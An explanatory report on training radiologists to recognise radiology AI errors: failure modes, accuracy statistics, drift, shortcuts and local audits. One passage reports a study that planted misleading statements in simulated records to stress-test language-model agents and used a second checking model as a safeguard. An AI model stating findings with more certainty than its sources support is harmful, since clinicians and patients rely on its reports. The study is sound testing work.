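# Training radiologists to detect AI errors: teaching methods, local audits and competence assessment

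## Background: AI tools in radiology and what it means to detect their errors

Radiology is the branch of medicine that uses images of the inside of the body to diagnose, monitor and treat disease, and radiologists are doctors who specialise in it. A clinician requests a scan, a radiographer takes it, and a radiologist studies the images, compares them with the patient's earlier ones and writes a report that the clinician acts on. The images may be X-rays, ultrasound, computed tomography (CT, which builds cross-sections of the body from many X-ray measurements) or magnetic resonance imaging (MRI, which builds them using magnetic fields and radio waves).

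A growing share of scans now reach the radiologist with output from an artificial intelligence (AI) program, such as a mark on the image, a number, a warning or sometimes a draft report. The programs are right most of the time. When one is wrong, the radiologist is often the last person who can notice before the error affects treatment, and manufacturers design their products on the assumption that the radiologist will check the output. a2z Radiology AI, whose software drafts reports on CT scans, states that the physician reviews the whole study independently and remains responsible for the diagnosis. Po-Hao Chen, a radiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, told Eadicicco, in *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026), that much of the performance of these algorithms comes from the expert who reviews their output. Their performance therefore depends heavily on whether that expert can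 tell good output from bad.

### Four kinds of tool

Triage tools screen new scans and move suspected emergencies, such as bleeding in the brain or a clot in the arteries of the lung, up the worklist (the queue of scans waiting for a radiologist) so that they are read sooner. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) cites one hospital where reordering the queue cut the average wait for a report on scans showing a lung clot from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes. If the tool misses an urgent scan, however, that scan waits behind the ones the tool has moved up. A simulation in the same review found that the longest waits could grow unless the hospital built in safeguards.

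Detection tools mark suspicious places on an image and usually label each with the suspected abnormality. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes a recent tool that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared for finding lung nodules, pneumothorax (air trapped between lung and chest wall) and other abnormalities on chest X-rays. Some hospitals run such a tool alongside the radiologist, and others run it afterwards to catch anything the radiologist missed. In one breast-screening programme described in the 2026 review, the AI checked mammograms that two human readers had already passed as normal, and a further reader looked at any it flagged. This found 0.7 to 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 women screened.

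Measurement tools produce a number, such as the volume of a tumour. They attract less attention than detection tools, yet Singh, Bapna and colleagues (2025) found that quantitative image analysis was the most common use when they sorted 1,016 US authorisations by function in *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices*. A wrong number can be hard to spot unless the reader repeats the measurement or checks the outline the program used to calculate it.

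Report drafting, in which the program writes text for the radiologist to edit and sign, is the newest of the four. a2z Radiology AI's product, which received European certification in November 2026, covers 182 findings on CT of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis. In the United States, by contrast, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device built on generative AI (models that compose new text or images) as of June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The agency has given several report drafters "breakthrough" status, most recently the one in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). That status is meant to ease development and review, but Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that it does not permit sale. American radiologists already read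 AI drafts under a research protocol, which had covered nearly 8 million examinations by 22 October 2026, by the company's own count in Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Mosaic Reporting Passes 100,000 Daily Radiology Reports*. Drafts also change what radiologists must check, because a draft can contain a false sentence anywhere or omit a finding from text that otherwise reads well, while a detection tool for one condition can be wrong only about that condition.

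### How many departments use them

The best national figures come from the UK, where the head of every radiology department responded to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. Three-quarters of departments used some form of AI, up from 69% the previous year, according to the College's *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*. The most common use was to help interpret images, in 58% of departments, while 41% used AI to help acquire images, 26% to prioritise scans and 11% to draft reports. The College suspects the true figure for image acquisition is higher, because scanner makers often build such software into their machines and departments don't notice it.

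These percentages count departments, so a hospital with one stroke tool counts the same as one with twenty AI tools, and they reveal little about how many scans AI processes. Figures from elsewhere are older or less reliable. AuntMinnieEurope's *EU AI Act brings radiology AI oversight into daily practice* reports that 48% of 572 European Society of Radiology members surveyed in 2024 used AI in clinical practice, though AI users may have been more likely to respond. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) reports that about a quarter of US hospitals had FDA-cleared imaging AI in 2022, and that few of them tested or monitored it comprehensively.

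Counts of authorised products are more exact but do not measure how widely the products are used. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 AI device authorisations on the FDA's list up to the end of 2025, including 331 from that year. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) describes a separate analysis of the same list, in which radiology accounts for 1,094 authorisations, or 76.5%. An updated version of an old product can appear as a new entry, and a listed product may have few users or none.

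*Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) identified 173 radiology AI products that had a CE mark, the certification a device needs for sale in the European Union, as of March 2023. Two-thirds had been studied in at least one peer-reviewed paper. Only 31% had evidence on anything beyond the software's feasibility or accuracy, such as its effect on radiologists' judgements, treatment or costs. A department that buys one of these tools will often have no published study from which to predict how well its own radiologists will work with it.

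### Counting right and wrong answers

Deciding whether an AI output is wrong requires a *reference standard*, which is the best available judgement of what the patient has. It might be a biopsy, a later scan that settles the diagnosis, or the agreement of several specialists who read the images without seeing the AI's output. Any of these can be wrong, and a weak reference standard makes every figure calculated from it unreliable.

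Set against the reference standard, a yes-or-no output can go wrong in two ways. A *false positive* is an alert on a patient who does not have the disease. A *false negative* is the absence of an alert on a patient who does. Three rates follow from counting these:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the disease whom the tool flags.
- *Specificity* is the share of patients without the disease whom it leaves unflagged.
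- *Positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that are correct.

Most tools compute a score for each scan and raise an alert when the score passes a cut-off, the *decision threshold*. If the hospital or the manufacturer lowers the threshold, the tool catches more disease but raises more false alarms; raising it has the opposite effect. A sensitivity figure therefore means little without the specificity at the same threshold. Human readers face the same trade-off. In a study of 61 readers and 360 prostate MRI examinations that the 2026 review cites, readers without AI flagged 94.3% of significant cancers at a commonly used cut-off but correctly cleared only 46.7% of patients without significant cancer.

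Sensitivity and specificity describe the tool from the point of view of somebody who already knows the diagnosis. A radiologist sitting in front of an alert does not know it, and wants the positive predictive value. That depends on how common the disease is (its prevalence), which no manufacturer can fix in advance:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

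In this example with invented numbers, a tool has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 94%, and two hospitals each run it on 1,000 scans. The disease is present in 10% of patients at Hospital A, which takes emergency referrals, and 2% at Hospital B, which mostly scans outpatients.

| | Hospital A (10%) | Hospital B (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 95 | 19 |
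| Missed patients | 5 | 1 |
| Patients without the disease | 900 | 980 |
| False alerts | 54 | about 59 |
| All alerts | 149 | about 78 |
| Positive predictive value | 64% | 24% |

Although the software has the same sensitivity and specificity in both hospitals, an alert is probably right in Hospital A and probably wrong in Hospital B. A radiologist who moves from A to B might wrongly conclude that the tool had broken. One who has only worked in B might learn to dismiss the alerts, which would be correct three times out of four but would also mean dismissing correct alerts for 19 patients with the disease.

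Sorting the alerts also takes time. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford, a past president of the Radiological Society of North America, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that this can make detection and triage algorithms slow radiologists down. The UK census is consistent with this. Among departments using AI for interpretation, 15% said it had added to their workload and 13% said it had reduced it.

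Of the 851 scans without an alert at Hospital A, five are from patients whose condition the AI missed. Hospital B has about 922 such scans, with one miss. A radiologist there could read scans for weeks before seeing a miss, and so would get little practice at noticing them.

The example is also simpler than real practice because it holds sensitivity and specificity constant. Hospitals differ in their scanners, imaging protocols and patients, and any of these differences can change how well the tool itself performs.

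### A wrong output and a failing model

"Detecting AI errors" covers two skills, and a person can have one without the other.

One is noticing that the tool's output for a particular patient is wrong. This is an image-reading skill, which the radiologist uses while the scan is open. When the output is a false positive, the tool has marked a spot, and the radiologist can check whether it is labelled correctly. A false negative leaves no mark, so the radiologist can catch it only by searching the whole scan as carefully as if there were no AI.

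The main obstacle to detecting AI errors is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence, or to look less carefully once the suggestion appears. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, describes how it might happen to a trainee. The AI labels a small spot suspicious, and the trainee studies the spot harder than they otherwise would and ends up reading it in a way that supports the label. The opposite fault, which Wu calls algorithmic aversion, is discounting the tool even when it is right. Radiologists at Hospital B could easily develop this habit.

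The other skill is noticing that *the model fails on a class of local patients*, such as people with metal implants or everyone scanned on one particular machine. A single scan can't show this, because a tool with 95% sensitivity misses one diseased patient in twenty even when it works as advertised. To detect the failure, someone has to count the misses across many diseased patients in that class and compare the miss rate with the advertised one.

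The count has to cover more cases than one might expect. Suppose, again for illustration, that the tool in Hospital B detects only 80% of disease on images from a portable X-ray machine that supplies one scan in ten. Of 10,000 scans, 1,000 come from that machine, and 20 of those show the disease. The tool will miss about four of the 20, compared with about one if it were working normally, at 95% sensitivity. If ten radiologists share the work, most will see none of the four misses, and one who does see a miss has no reason to connect it with the machine. Even pooling all 20 cases may not give a clear answer. Four or more misses would be strong evidence of a problem, since a tool working normally would miss that many less than 2% of the time. But a tool whose sensitivity had dropped to 80% would still miss three or fewer about 41% of the time, so the drop could go unnoticed.

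If the radiologist overlooks the same abnormality as the AI, nobody records an error until the disease becomes apparent some other way, perhaps months later in another clinic. Hospitals therefore need records that link the AI's outputs to patients' eventual diagnoses to find a failing model. One response is to pool data between hospitals, as the American College of Radiology does through Assess-AI, a registry that helps practices monitor the AI they have installed.

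The two skills are easy to confuse, as a remark in the UK census shows. A radiologist wrote that AI slows down their reporting of acute strokes because they have to check it and often conclude that it is incorrect. This radiologist is detecting errors in individual patients' cases, and seems conscientious about it. But we can't tell from the remark whether "often" means 5% of scans or 30%, or whether the errors cluster in a particular kind of patient, and the radiologist may not know either.

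The skills reinforce each other. A radiologist who knows that the tool does badly on portable films will search those films more carefully. But knowing this pattern is not enough to judge whether the tool is right about a particular film. In the example above, the tool still detects disease in four out of five diseased patients imaged on the portable machine, and dismissing its alerts there would be a mistake.

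### AI literacy and competence

*AI literacy* is general knowledge of how AI works, what it is good for and what its risks are. *Competence* is the demonstrated ability to do a task to a stated standard. In this report, the task is finding AI errors in real or realistic cases.

Distribution shift is a difference between the patients, scanners or protocols on which developers trained a model and those it is now used with. A radiologist who is literate in AI can define the term and give an example, but may have no idea how to test for its effects. If a department replaced its CT scanner in March, a radiologist checking whether the lung-nodule tool still works would have to gather scans from before and after the change and establish a reference standard for each. The radiologist would then count the misses and false alerts in both groups, check that the patients are comparable, and judge whether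 any difference is bigger than chance would produce. In an opinion paper reported by AuntMinnieEurope, Clemente García-Hidalgo, of a university hospital in Murcia, Spain, stresses this gap between defining a problem and knowing how to investigate it.

The same gap exists at the level of the individual patient. A radiologist who can explain automation bias in an exam may still follow an incorrect AI mark on a busy night shift. To test for this, an examiner would have to show them incorrect marks and observe how they respond.

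## How radiology AI fails and what signs each failure leaves

An examiner who wants to show radiologists incorrect AI marks first has to decide which errors to include. A tool's errors cluster in particular kinds of patient, image, finding or workflow, and each recurring pattern is a *failure mode*. The best evidence on failure modes comes from hospitals that ran a tool on their own patients and sorted its errors by cause. This evidence is probably incomplete, since Stogiannos, Cuocolo and colleagues (2025) warn in *Recognising errors in AI implementation in radiology* that negative results about AI often go unpublished.

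### What hospitals found when they sorted the errors

In 2021 a group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested two tools from the company Aidoc. Voter, Meram and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic accuracy and failure mode analysis of a deep learning algorithm*, examined the one for bleeding inside the skull. Voter, Larson and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Failure Mode Analysis of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, examined the one for broken necks. The Wisconsin figures below come from two news reports, Ridley's *How well can AI software spot intracranial bleeding on head CT?* and Ridley's *Does radiology AI need more clinical validation?*

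Three similar evaluations appeared in 2026. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2026) tested Aidoc's haemorrhage tool in a Geneva emergency department, with its output hidden from the radiologists. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues, 2026) tested Aidoc's tools for pulmonary embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lung) at Emory University's hospitals. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (Nakamura, Wada and colleagues, 2026) tested Fujifilm software in Tokyo on X-rays of patients lying on their backs.

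| Evaluation | Sample | Sensitivity | Specificity | Features of the missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter and colleagues, haemorrhage | 3,605 head CTs, 349 with bleeding | 92.3% | 97.7% | Accuracy varied with age, earlier neurosurgery, and the type and number of bleeds |
| Voter and colleagues, neck fracture | 1,904 neck CTs, 122 with fractures | 54.9% | 94.1% | Old fractures; fractures of bony spurs and of the vertebral body |
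| Pedrini and colleagues, haemorrhage | 2,153 head CTs, 331 with bleeding | 84.0% | 94.4% | Thin, small or faint bleeds, usually at a single site |
| Mansuri and colleagues, lung clot | 30,678 CTs of the lung arteries, 3,279 with clots | 86.8% | 99.1% | Clots in small branches, older clots, clots in the left lung only |
| Nakamura and colleagues, pneumothorax | 454 sides of the chest, 114 with pneumothorax | 61.0% | 94.3% | Small air pockets, air low in the chest, rotated patients |

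The two haemorrhage studies found similar kinds of false alarm. Fresh blood looks bright on CT, and 77% of the false alarms in Wisconsin were harmless structures that also look bright. Of the 101 in Geneva, 35 were thickened folds of the membrane around the brain, and most of the rest were dense masses, artefacts, calcifications and blood vessels. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* (2025) reports a similar mixture, in which calcification was the most common cause, accounting for 16 of 46 false alarms. Teachers can expect a haemorrhage tool to make this kind of error, and Pedrini and colleagues think radiologists would easily recognise most examples.

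The misses in Geneva are more useful for training. Of the 53 missed bleeds, 27 were subdural (between the brain and its outer membrane). Nineteen of those were fresh layers only 2 to 5 mm thick, mainly along the same membrane folds that set off so many false alarms. Radiologists can learn to check these folds, where the tool both missed bleeds and raised false alarms. Trainee radiologists working without the tool missed only 12 bleeds, and the tool flagged six of these.

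Lists of known errors are specific to each product. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (2026) tested three haemorrhage detection tools on the same cases and found that they often made different errors. A department that changes supplier therefore has to start a new list.

The Wisconsin neck-fracture result looks alarming beside later ones. A 2024 abstract from the American Roentgen Ray Society (ARRS) reports that Aidoc's tool found 90 of 108 fractures (83.3% sensitivity). *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application* (2026) reports 90.3% sensitivity for a neck-fracture application in a selected sample of 328 patients. Both counted only acute fractures, whereas old fractures were over-represented among the misses in Wisconsin, so the task may have been easier in the later studies. The software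 may also have improved, and the published figures don't separate the two explanations.

The reference standard needs the same scrutiny. Pedrini and colleagues compared the tool with the senior radiologist's final report, so a bleed that both missed would count as a true negative. Mansuri and colleagues used a language model to extract diagnoses from reports, and excluded 9,812 of the original 40,490 scans because the report was undecided or described the scan as inadequate. Scans were usually inadequate because of poor contrast timing, artefacts or breathing motion, so the study's main figures are weak evidence of how the tool performs on poor images. Some apparent AI errors are actually label errors. In *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Acute Heart Failure* (2025), a chest radiologist reviewed a model's 126 apparent mistakes and found discrepancies in the report-derived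 labels for 48 of them.

### Why one accuracy figure hides the pattern

Overall sensitivity is an average over groups of diseased patients, weighted by the size of each group:

overall sensitivity = sum over groups of (share of diseased patients in the group × sensitivity in the group)

In Geneva, the tool caught 69.2% of haemorrhages in patients bleeding at one location and 95.2% in those bleeding at several. These groups made up 43.2% and 56.8% of haemorrhage patients, so the published sensitivity of 84.0% (0.432 × 69.2% + 0.568 × 95.2%) is an average that describes neither group. If 80% of haemorrhage patients at another hospital had single-location bleeds, the software's sensitivity there would be 74.4%, even with the same detection rate in each group. This may explain part of the spread that Pedrini and colleagues found across six sites using Aidoc's haemorrhage software, where sensitivity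 ranged from 68.2% to 92.3%.

The cases that AI detects most easily are often those where radiologists need the least help. At Emory, the tool found 99.3% of clots straddling the main fork of the lung arteries, which few radiologists would miss, but 72.9% of those in the smallest branches described. *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery* (2026) reports a similar pattern for tools that look for blocked brain arteries. In one evaluation, sensitivity was above 87% for blockages in the first segment of the middle cerebral artery and 69.2% for those in the second. Mansuri and colleagues point out that a tool which does well mainly on findings humans already see may add little where readers need help.

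Breaking results down by subgroup can mislead when the subgroups are small. Zia, Fletcher and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software for intracranial haemorrhage*, found an overall sensitivity of 85.7%, with 90.1% in inpatients and 53.8% in outpatients. But the software caught seven of only 13 outpatient bleeds, so the true outpatient sensitivity could plausibly lie anywhere from 25% to 81%. Reddy, in *When Accuracy is Not Enough*, argues for analysing errors by clinical context but adds that small groups produce only noise.

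### Unfamiliar patients

Training an AI tool on a set of images doesn't guarantee sensible output for patients unlike those in the set. Patients who have had surgery are a common example. *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* (2026) examined 495 head CTs taken after doctors had treated a stroke through a catheter in the artery. The tool found 95.9% of the bleeds but also flagged 46 of the 298 scans without one (15.4%), compared with 3.7% for routine reports. Many false alarms arose where normal tissue looked bright next to dark, dead tissue. The signs of this failure are a mark on such a border in a treated patient and, across a series of cases, a concentration of false alarms among treated patients.

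The published analyses barely cover children. The Geneva study took patients aged 16 and over, and both Wisconsin studies took adults, so a paediatric department can't rely on their results for reassurance. A child's growth plate, a normal gap near the end of a growing bone, can resemble a fracture line, and a tool trained on adults may mark it as one. *Current and emerging artificial intelligence applications in chest imaging* (2021), a review, discusses a pneumothorax system built for children's X-rays that reached 86% accuracy. In a single case, the obvious sign is the patient's age, which should prompt the reader to check whether the manufacturer intended the tool for children. Over a series, error rates would differ by age group.

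AI can fail on rare diseases, and on rare forms of common ones, because training sets hold too few examples. The only large pneumothorax that the Tokyo tool missed was loculated (scar or adhesions had walled the air off in a pocket). The tool's colour map highlighted the shadow around the air but not the air itself. A hurried reader could have taken this for a correct detection of something else, particularly as the tool uses the same colour map for nodules, consolidation and pneumothorax without labelling which it has found. Failures on rare disease are also hard to detect in a series of cases, since one department may see only a handful in a year.

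Measurement tools can fail on unusual anatomy while still producing a tidy outline. *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"* (Ma, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "silent failure" for a cancer boundary that looks anatomically plausible but is wrong. *BAT-RM* (2026) reviews the worst outlines from a program that outlines organs and tumours for radiotherapy, and attributes 45% to extreme anatomy, 25% to changes after surgery and 20% to image artefacts. It defines failure relative to the program's own lowest tenth of scores, so the percentages show why the program fails but not how often. In an individual case, a radiologist can catch such an error only by checking the outline on the image before using the measurement.

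### Unfamiliar images

A patient too ill to stand has a chest X-ray lying down, often from a portable machine. Air around the lung (pneumothorax) then tends to collect at the front and base of the chest, where its edge is less obvious than at the top. In Tokyo the tool caught 69.5% of pneumothoraces in the upper zone and 37.5% in the lower. The odds of detection were about 84% lower when the patient was rotated, after adjustment for other features, but this estimate is imprecise because only 15 of the 114 pneumothoraces were on rotated films. Ten of the 19 false alarms were skin folds. On a single film, a radiologist can see that the spine is off-centre between the collarbones or that the marked line is a fold of skin. Across a series, there would be more errors on supine than upright films.

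Movement also leaves visible blur, and dense bone or metal leaves streaks through *beam hardening*, a change in the X-ray beam as it passes through dense material. Artefacts caused 16 of the Geneva false alarms, and the ARRS abstract lists sites of removed surgical hardware among the places AI wrongly marked as fractures.

An AI failure caused by a new scanner or protocol may leave no sign that a person can see. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 British examinations. The system would have recalled 6.3% of women imaged on an older Hologic machine and 10.9% of those imaged on a newer one from the same maker. Equipment differs widely within a single screening programme. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (2026) covered 498 machines in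 the UK and found that processing settings and software versions varied and changed over time.

Still, image quality should be investigated as a possible cause of failure, not assumed to be the cause. Voter and colleagues found no systematic difference in computed image features between the haemorrhage scans on which AI and radiologist agreed and those on which they disagreed. They never explained why the haemorrhage tool did worse in Wisconsin than in earlier publications. In the neck study, scanner model was not significantly associated with performance.

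### Shortcuts

A model takes a *shortcut* when it relies on something that accompanied the disease in its training images instead of the disease itself. The standard example is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to let air out of the chest. Many archived X-rays labelled as pneumothorax were taken after the drain was inserted, so a model can score well by detecting drains.

*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes a test by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues of a pneumothorax model trained on a public X-ray collection. The model's AUC was 0.940 on images with chest drains and 0.770 on those without. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with 0.5 equal to guessing. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* (2022) found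 the same pattern in CheXNet, an early research model, on supine films. This matters clinically because the patients without drains are the ones whose pneumothorax is still untreated.

The Tokyo study is some evidence that a commercial tool can avoid relying on drains. Drains were present in 45% of the pneumothoraces the tool detected and 42% of those it missed. A strong dependence on drains would probably have shown up in this comparison, but a sample of 114 is too small to rule out a modest effect. The comparison also doesn't show whether drains cause false alarms in patients whose lung has re-expanded.

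Other shortcuts are harder to guess. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) cites a dataset in which the scanner's identity perfectly predicted the hip-fracture labels. A colour map of the regions that influenced the model may not reveal a shortcut. In *Mask of Truth* (2025), researchers covered parts of medical images to find out which parts models needed. They concluded from eye photographs that a map could highlight the correct region while the model used the wrong feature within it.

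An AI tool may detect pneumothorax by recognising the chest drain used to treat it. If the tool places its mark on the drain, the radiologist can spot this in a single case. Without such a mark, nothing looks wrong when the patient has both a drain and a pneumothorax, because the output is correct. Across a series of cases, the sign is a difference in sensitivity between patients with and without a drain.

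### Findings outside the tool's task

The Tokyo product covers only nodules, consolidation and pneumothorax, so an unmarked image is no evidence that the ribs are intact. If a reader relies on it and misses a rib fracture, the tool and reader have failed in combination, because the software worked as designed. The risk grows when the product's name or display suggests a wider scope. Stogiannos and colleagues note that manufacturers often do not publish the statement of intended use, which makes the scope hard to check.

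The type of scan can also limit what the AI checks. Aidoc has one product that looks for clots on dedicated scans of the lung arteries and another for clots that turn up by chance on other CTs. A hospital with only the first has no AI check for clots on a routine cancer follow-up CT. Mansuri and colleagues found that even the second product flagged only 336 of 457 incidental clots (73.5%).

When a tool marks nothing because a finding is outside its task, the reader has no sign of the failure. A tool can also mislabel such a finding, as in Geneva, where the tool marked 16 dense masses as bleeding. Such a mark is a false positive for haemorrhage, but the finding may need urgent attention, so a reader who rejects the label should still work out what the marked spot is. Over a series of cases, the sign is repeated missed diagnoses of conditions that no installed tool covers.

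### Poor calibration

A model's scores are *well calibrated* if they match how often patients have the disease. For example, about 70% of patients with a score of 0.7 should have it. A model can be poorly calibrated and still rank patients well. Suppose a new detector raises every score by 0.05. The order of the patients and the AUC stay the same, but everyone who used to score just below the decision threshold now sets off an alert. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (2023) explains that a fixed threshold relies on new images still resembling the ones used to choose it.

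Kelly and colleagues had this problem when they ran Google's system at two London screening services without letting it affect care. They had set the threshold using images from 2016. In 2023 the system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The AUC was 0.98, the same as on the older data. After about two weeks they reset the threshold, and the system's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%.

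A single high score can be right or wrong even when the model is well calibrated, so a reader could not have detected the fault from one mammogram. The sign was the recall rate across thousands of women. London's upward shift in scores was easier to notice than a downward shift, which makes alerts rarer and interrupts radiologists less. The missed disease may then surface only months later.

### Drift and software updates

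*Drift* is a change in a model's performance after installation. Often the model stays the same, but the hospital takes on different patients, a new disease appears, or a manufacturer updates the software that processes the images. *The impact of updated imaging software* (2025) tested breast-cancer models on ultrasound images from before and after such an update. Some generalised well and others poorly.

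Drift is hard to detect even across a series of examinations. Recall rates in the London deployment varied markedly from week to week, and the 9,266 examinations included only 73 cancers found at screening. A department watching weekly figures would struggle to tell a decline from ordinary fluctuation, and would need many months of data to draw any conclusion about missed cancers.

An update to the AI itself changes its scores suddenly. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran two versions of the Transpara mammography system on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10. The new version gave the top score to 689 of the 737 cancers that screening had found, a clear improvement on the old version's 642. But 11 cancers lost their top score, and both radiologists had recorded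 at least intermediate suspicion for three of them.

Of 200 interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, the old version gave 90 the top score and the new version gave 89. Between versions, 23 cancers gained the top score and 24 lost it. Among 3,071 women whom radiologists had recalled needlessly, the number with the top score rose from 774 to 963. A radiologist who had spent two years learning the old version's habits would have had to relearn some of them, and could not have detected the change from any single examination. Across a series of examinations, the sign is a sudden shift in the scores or the alert rate on the date of the update, which is easy to find if someone has recorded that date. Mansuri and colleagues could not confirm that Emory had been running the version the FDA cleared.

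### Wrong series and missing results

One CT examination usually contains several *series*, such as images processed for bone or soft tissue, or images taken before and after a contrast injection. A routing rule selects the series for the AI. If somebody renames a protocol, the rule may send the wrong series or none, and the AI then produces a poor result or no result even though the model itself works well.

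AI tools sometimes return no result for a scan. *Incorporating algorithmic uncertainty into a clinical machine deep learning algorithm* (2023) describes a head-CT tool that returned no prediction for 16.8% of 1,000 consecutive scans. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* (2025) cites a haemorrhage-detection product that failed to process 5.5% of haemorrhage cases. If the viewing software shows a blank both for "nothing found" and for "not analysed", radiologists will mistake some unanalysed scans for negative ones.

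Failures can also occur when the AI's output is sent back to the radiologist. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (2025) describes early tests of a Moscow system that found faults in how it labelled and displayed its output. Many integration failures leave a sign in the individual case, such as a series name, a time stamp or a "not processed" message, if the display includes it. Across many cases, the sign is that the department receives fewer results than it had eligible scans.

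### Report-drafting and vision-language models

A *vision-language model* takes images and text as input and produces text that is usually grammatical and in the usual style even where it is wrong. The evidence below comes from benchmarks and simulations rather than radiologists' signed reports, so it is better at showing which kinds of error occur than how often they occur in practice. The word "hallucination" can also confuse readers, because *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) takes its main clinical figures from studies of nodule marks on chest X-rays, and those rates can't be applied to drafted text.

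*Invented findings* are statements that nothing on the image supports. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) found them in general-purpose models, along with findings placed in the wrong location. Sussan, Brawley and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-4 With Vision in Neuroradiology Board-Style Exam Questions*, cite earlier work in which models misidentified even the type of scan. A radiologist can catch an invented finding by checking the image at the location given in the draft.

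*Omitted findings* are harder to spot, and RadLE found that under-detection was common among the models' perceptual errors. In *ClinEdge* (2026), clinicians sorted leading models' failures on difficult real cases into 18 types. They judged the most dangerous image failures to be partial reads, in which a model identifies only some of what an image shows. A partial read can be worse than a wholly wrong one because the correct part encourages trust. Some wrong diagnoses also led to wrong treatment advice, so agreement between a draft's findings and its conclusion is no evidence that either is right. In one answer, a model stated that a CT scan was missing although the testers had supplied it, which is an integration failure that appears in the text of the answer.

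*Wrong side* and *hidden doubt* failures can occur even when an AI works only with text. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) had six language models write documents, such as summaries for cancer meetings, from simulated records. In many scenarios, the researchers planted a plausible but misleading statement in one record, such as a transfer letter that gave the left side when the department's own report gave the right. They also checked whether the models expressed more certainty than the sources supported, for example by calling an embolism "excluded" based on an old scan from elsewhere.

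With only basic access controls, between 7.3% and 27.1% of attempts contained at least one high-severity error, depending on the model. Adding automatic rules and a second model that checked each entry lowered the average from 19.4% to 13.2%. The models opened the misleading document in 83% of attempts whether or not they then made an error, so the errors came from how they weighed the evidence. Because the test used no images and its cases were deliberately difficult, these rates predict little about a product that drafts reports from ordinary scans. The types of error are still useful for training radiologists, since drafting software that reads earlier reports can copy an old mistake in the same way.

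A colleague who is unsure tends to write "possible" or suggest another scan, but a fluent AI draft may describe a borderline shadow as definitely present or definitely absent, so readers lose a cue they depend on. In a single case, the sign is wording firmer than the image justifies. Across a series of cases, the sign is that radiologists keep making the same edits: deleting an invented phrase, changing the side, adding a kind of finding the draft omitted, or softening a conclusion.

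### Failures that no single case reveals

AI output gives no sign of the findings it omits, such as a thin subdural bleed, a rib fracture outside the tool's scope or a nodule missing from a draft report. A radiologist can still catch them by searching the whole scan.

Other failures can be detected only across many patients. They include poor calibration, drift, shortcuts that happen to give the right answer, and the effects of a software update or of a scanner change that leaves images looking normal. A careful reader can correct an individual wrong output that results from one of these failures, but only a local audit can reveal the failure itself.

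| Failure mode | Sign in a single case | Sign in a series | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, faint or old disease | None in the output; the disease is visible on a full search | Misses cluster by size, site or age of the finding | Search the tool's known weak sites on every scan |
| Harmless look-alikes | Mark on a calcification, vessel or skin fold | The same structures recur among false alarms | Name the structure before dismissing the mark |
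| Unfamiliar patient | Signs of surgery, a child, unusual anatomy | Errors concentrate in one patient group | Check the intended use; read without relying on the tool |
| Visibly poor or unusual image | Rotation, blur, metal streaks | More errors on portable or supine films | Seek another view or repeat the scan if the answer matters |
| New scanner or protocol | Often none | Alert rate differs between machines | Compare results from before and after the change |
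| Shortcut | Mark on a drain or other device; none if the answer is right | Sensitivity differs with and without the device | Look for the disease itself; group past cases by device |
| Finding outside the task | None in the output, or a mark with the wrong label | Missed diagnoses that no tool covers | Display the tool's scope at the workstation |
| Poor calibration | None | Alert rate far from the expected level | Ask the manufacturer to review the threshold |
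| Drift | None | Gradual change in alert rate or accuracy | Look for changes in patients, equipment and protocols |
| AI software update | None, unless both versions score the same scan | Sudden step on the update date | Run both versions on a stored set of cases |
| Wrong series or missing result | Wrong series name, or no result; none if the display shows a blank for both negative and unprocessed scans | Fewer results than eligible scans | Treat the scan as unanalysed and tell the imaging IT team |
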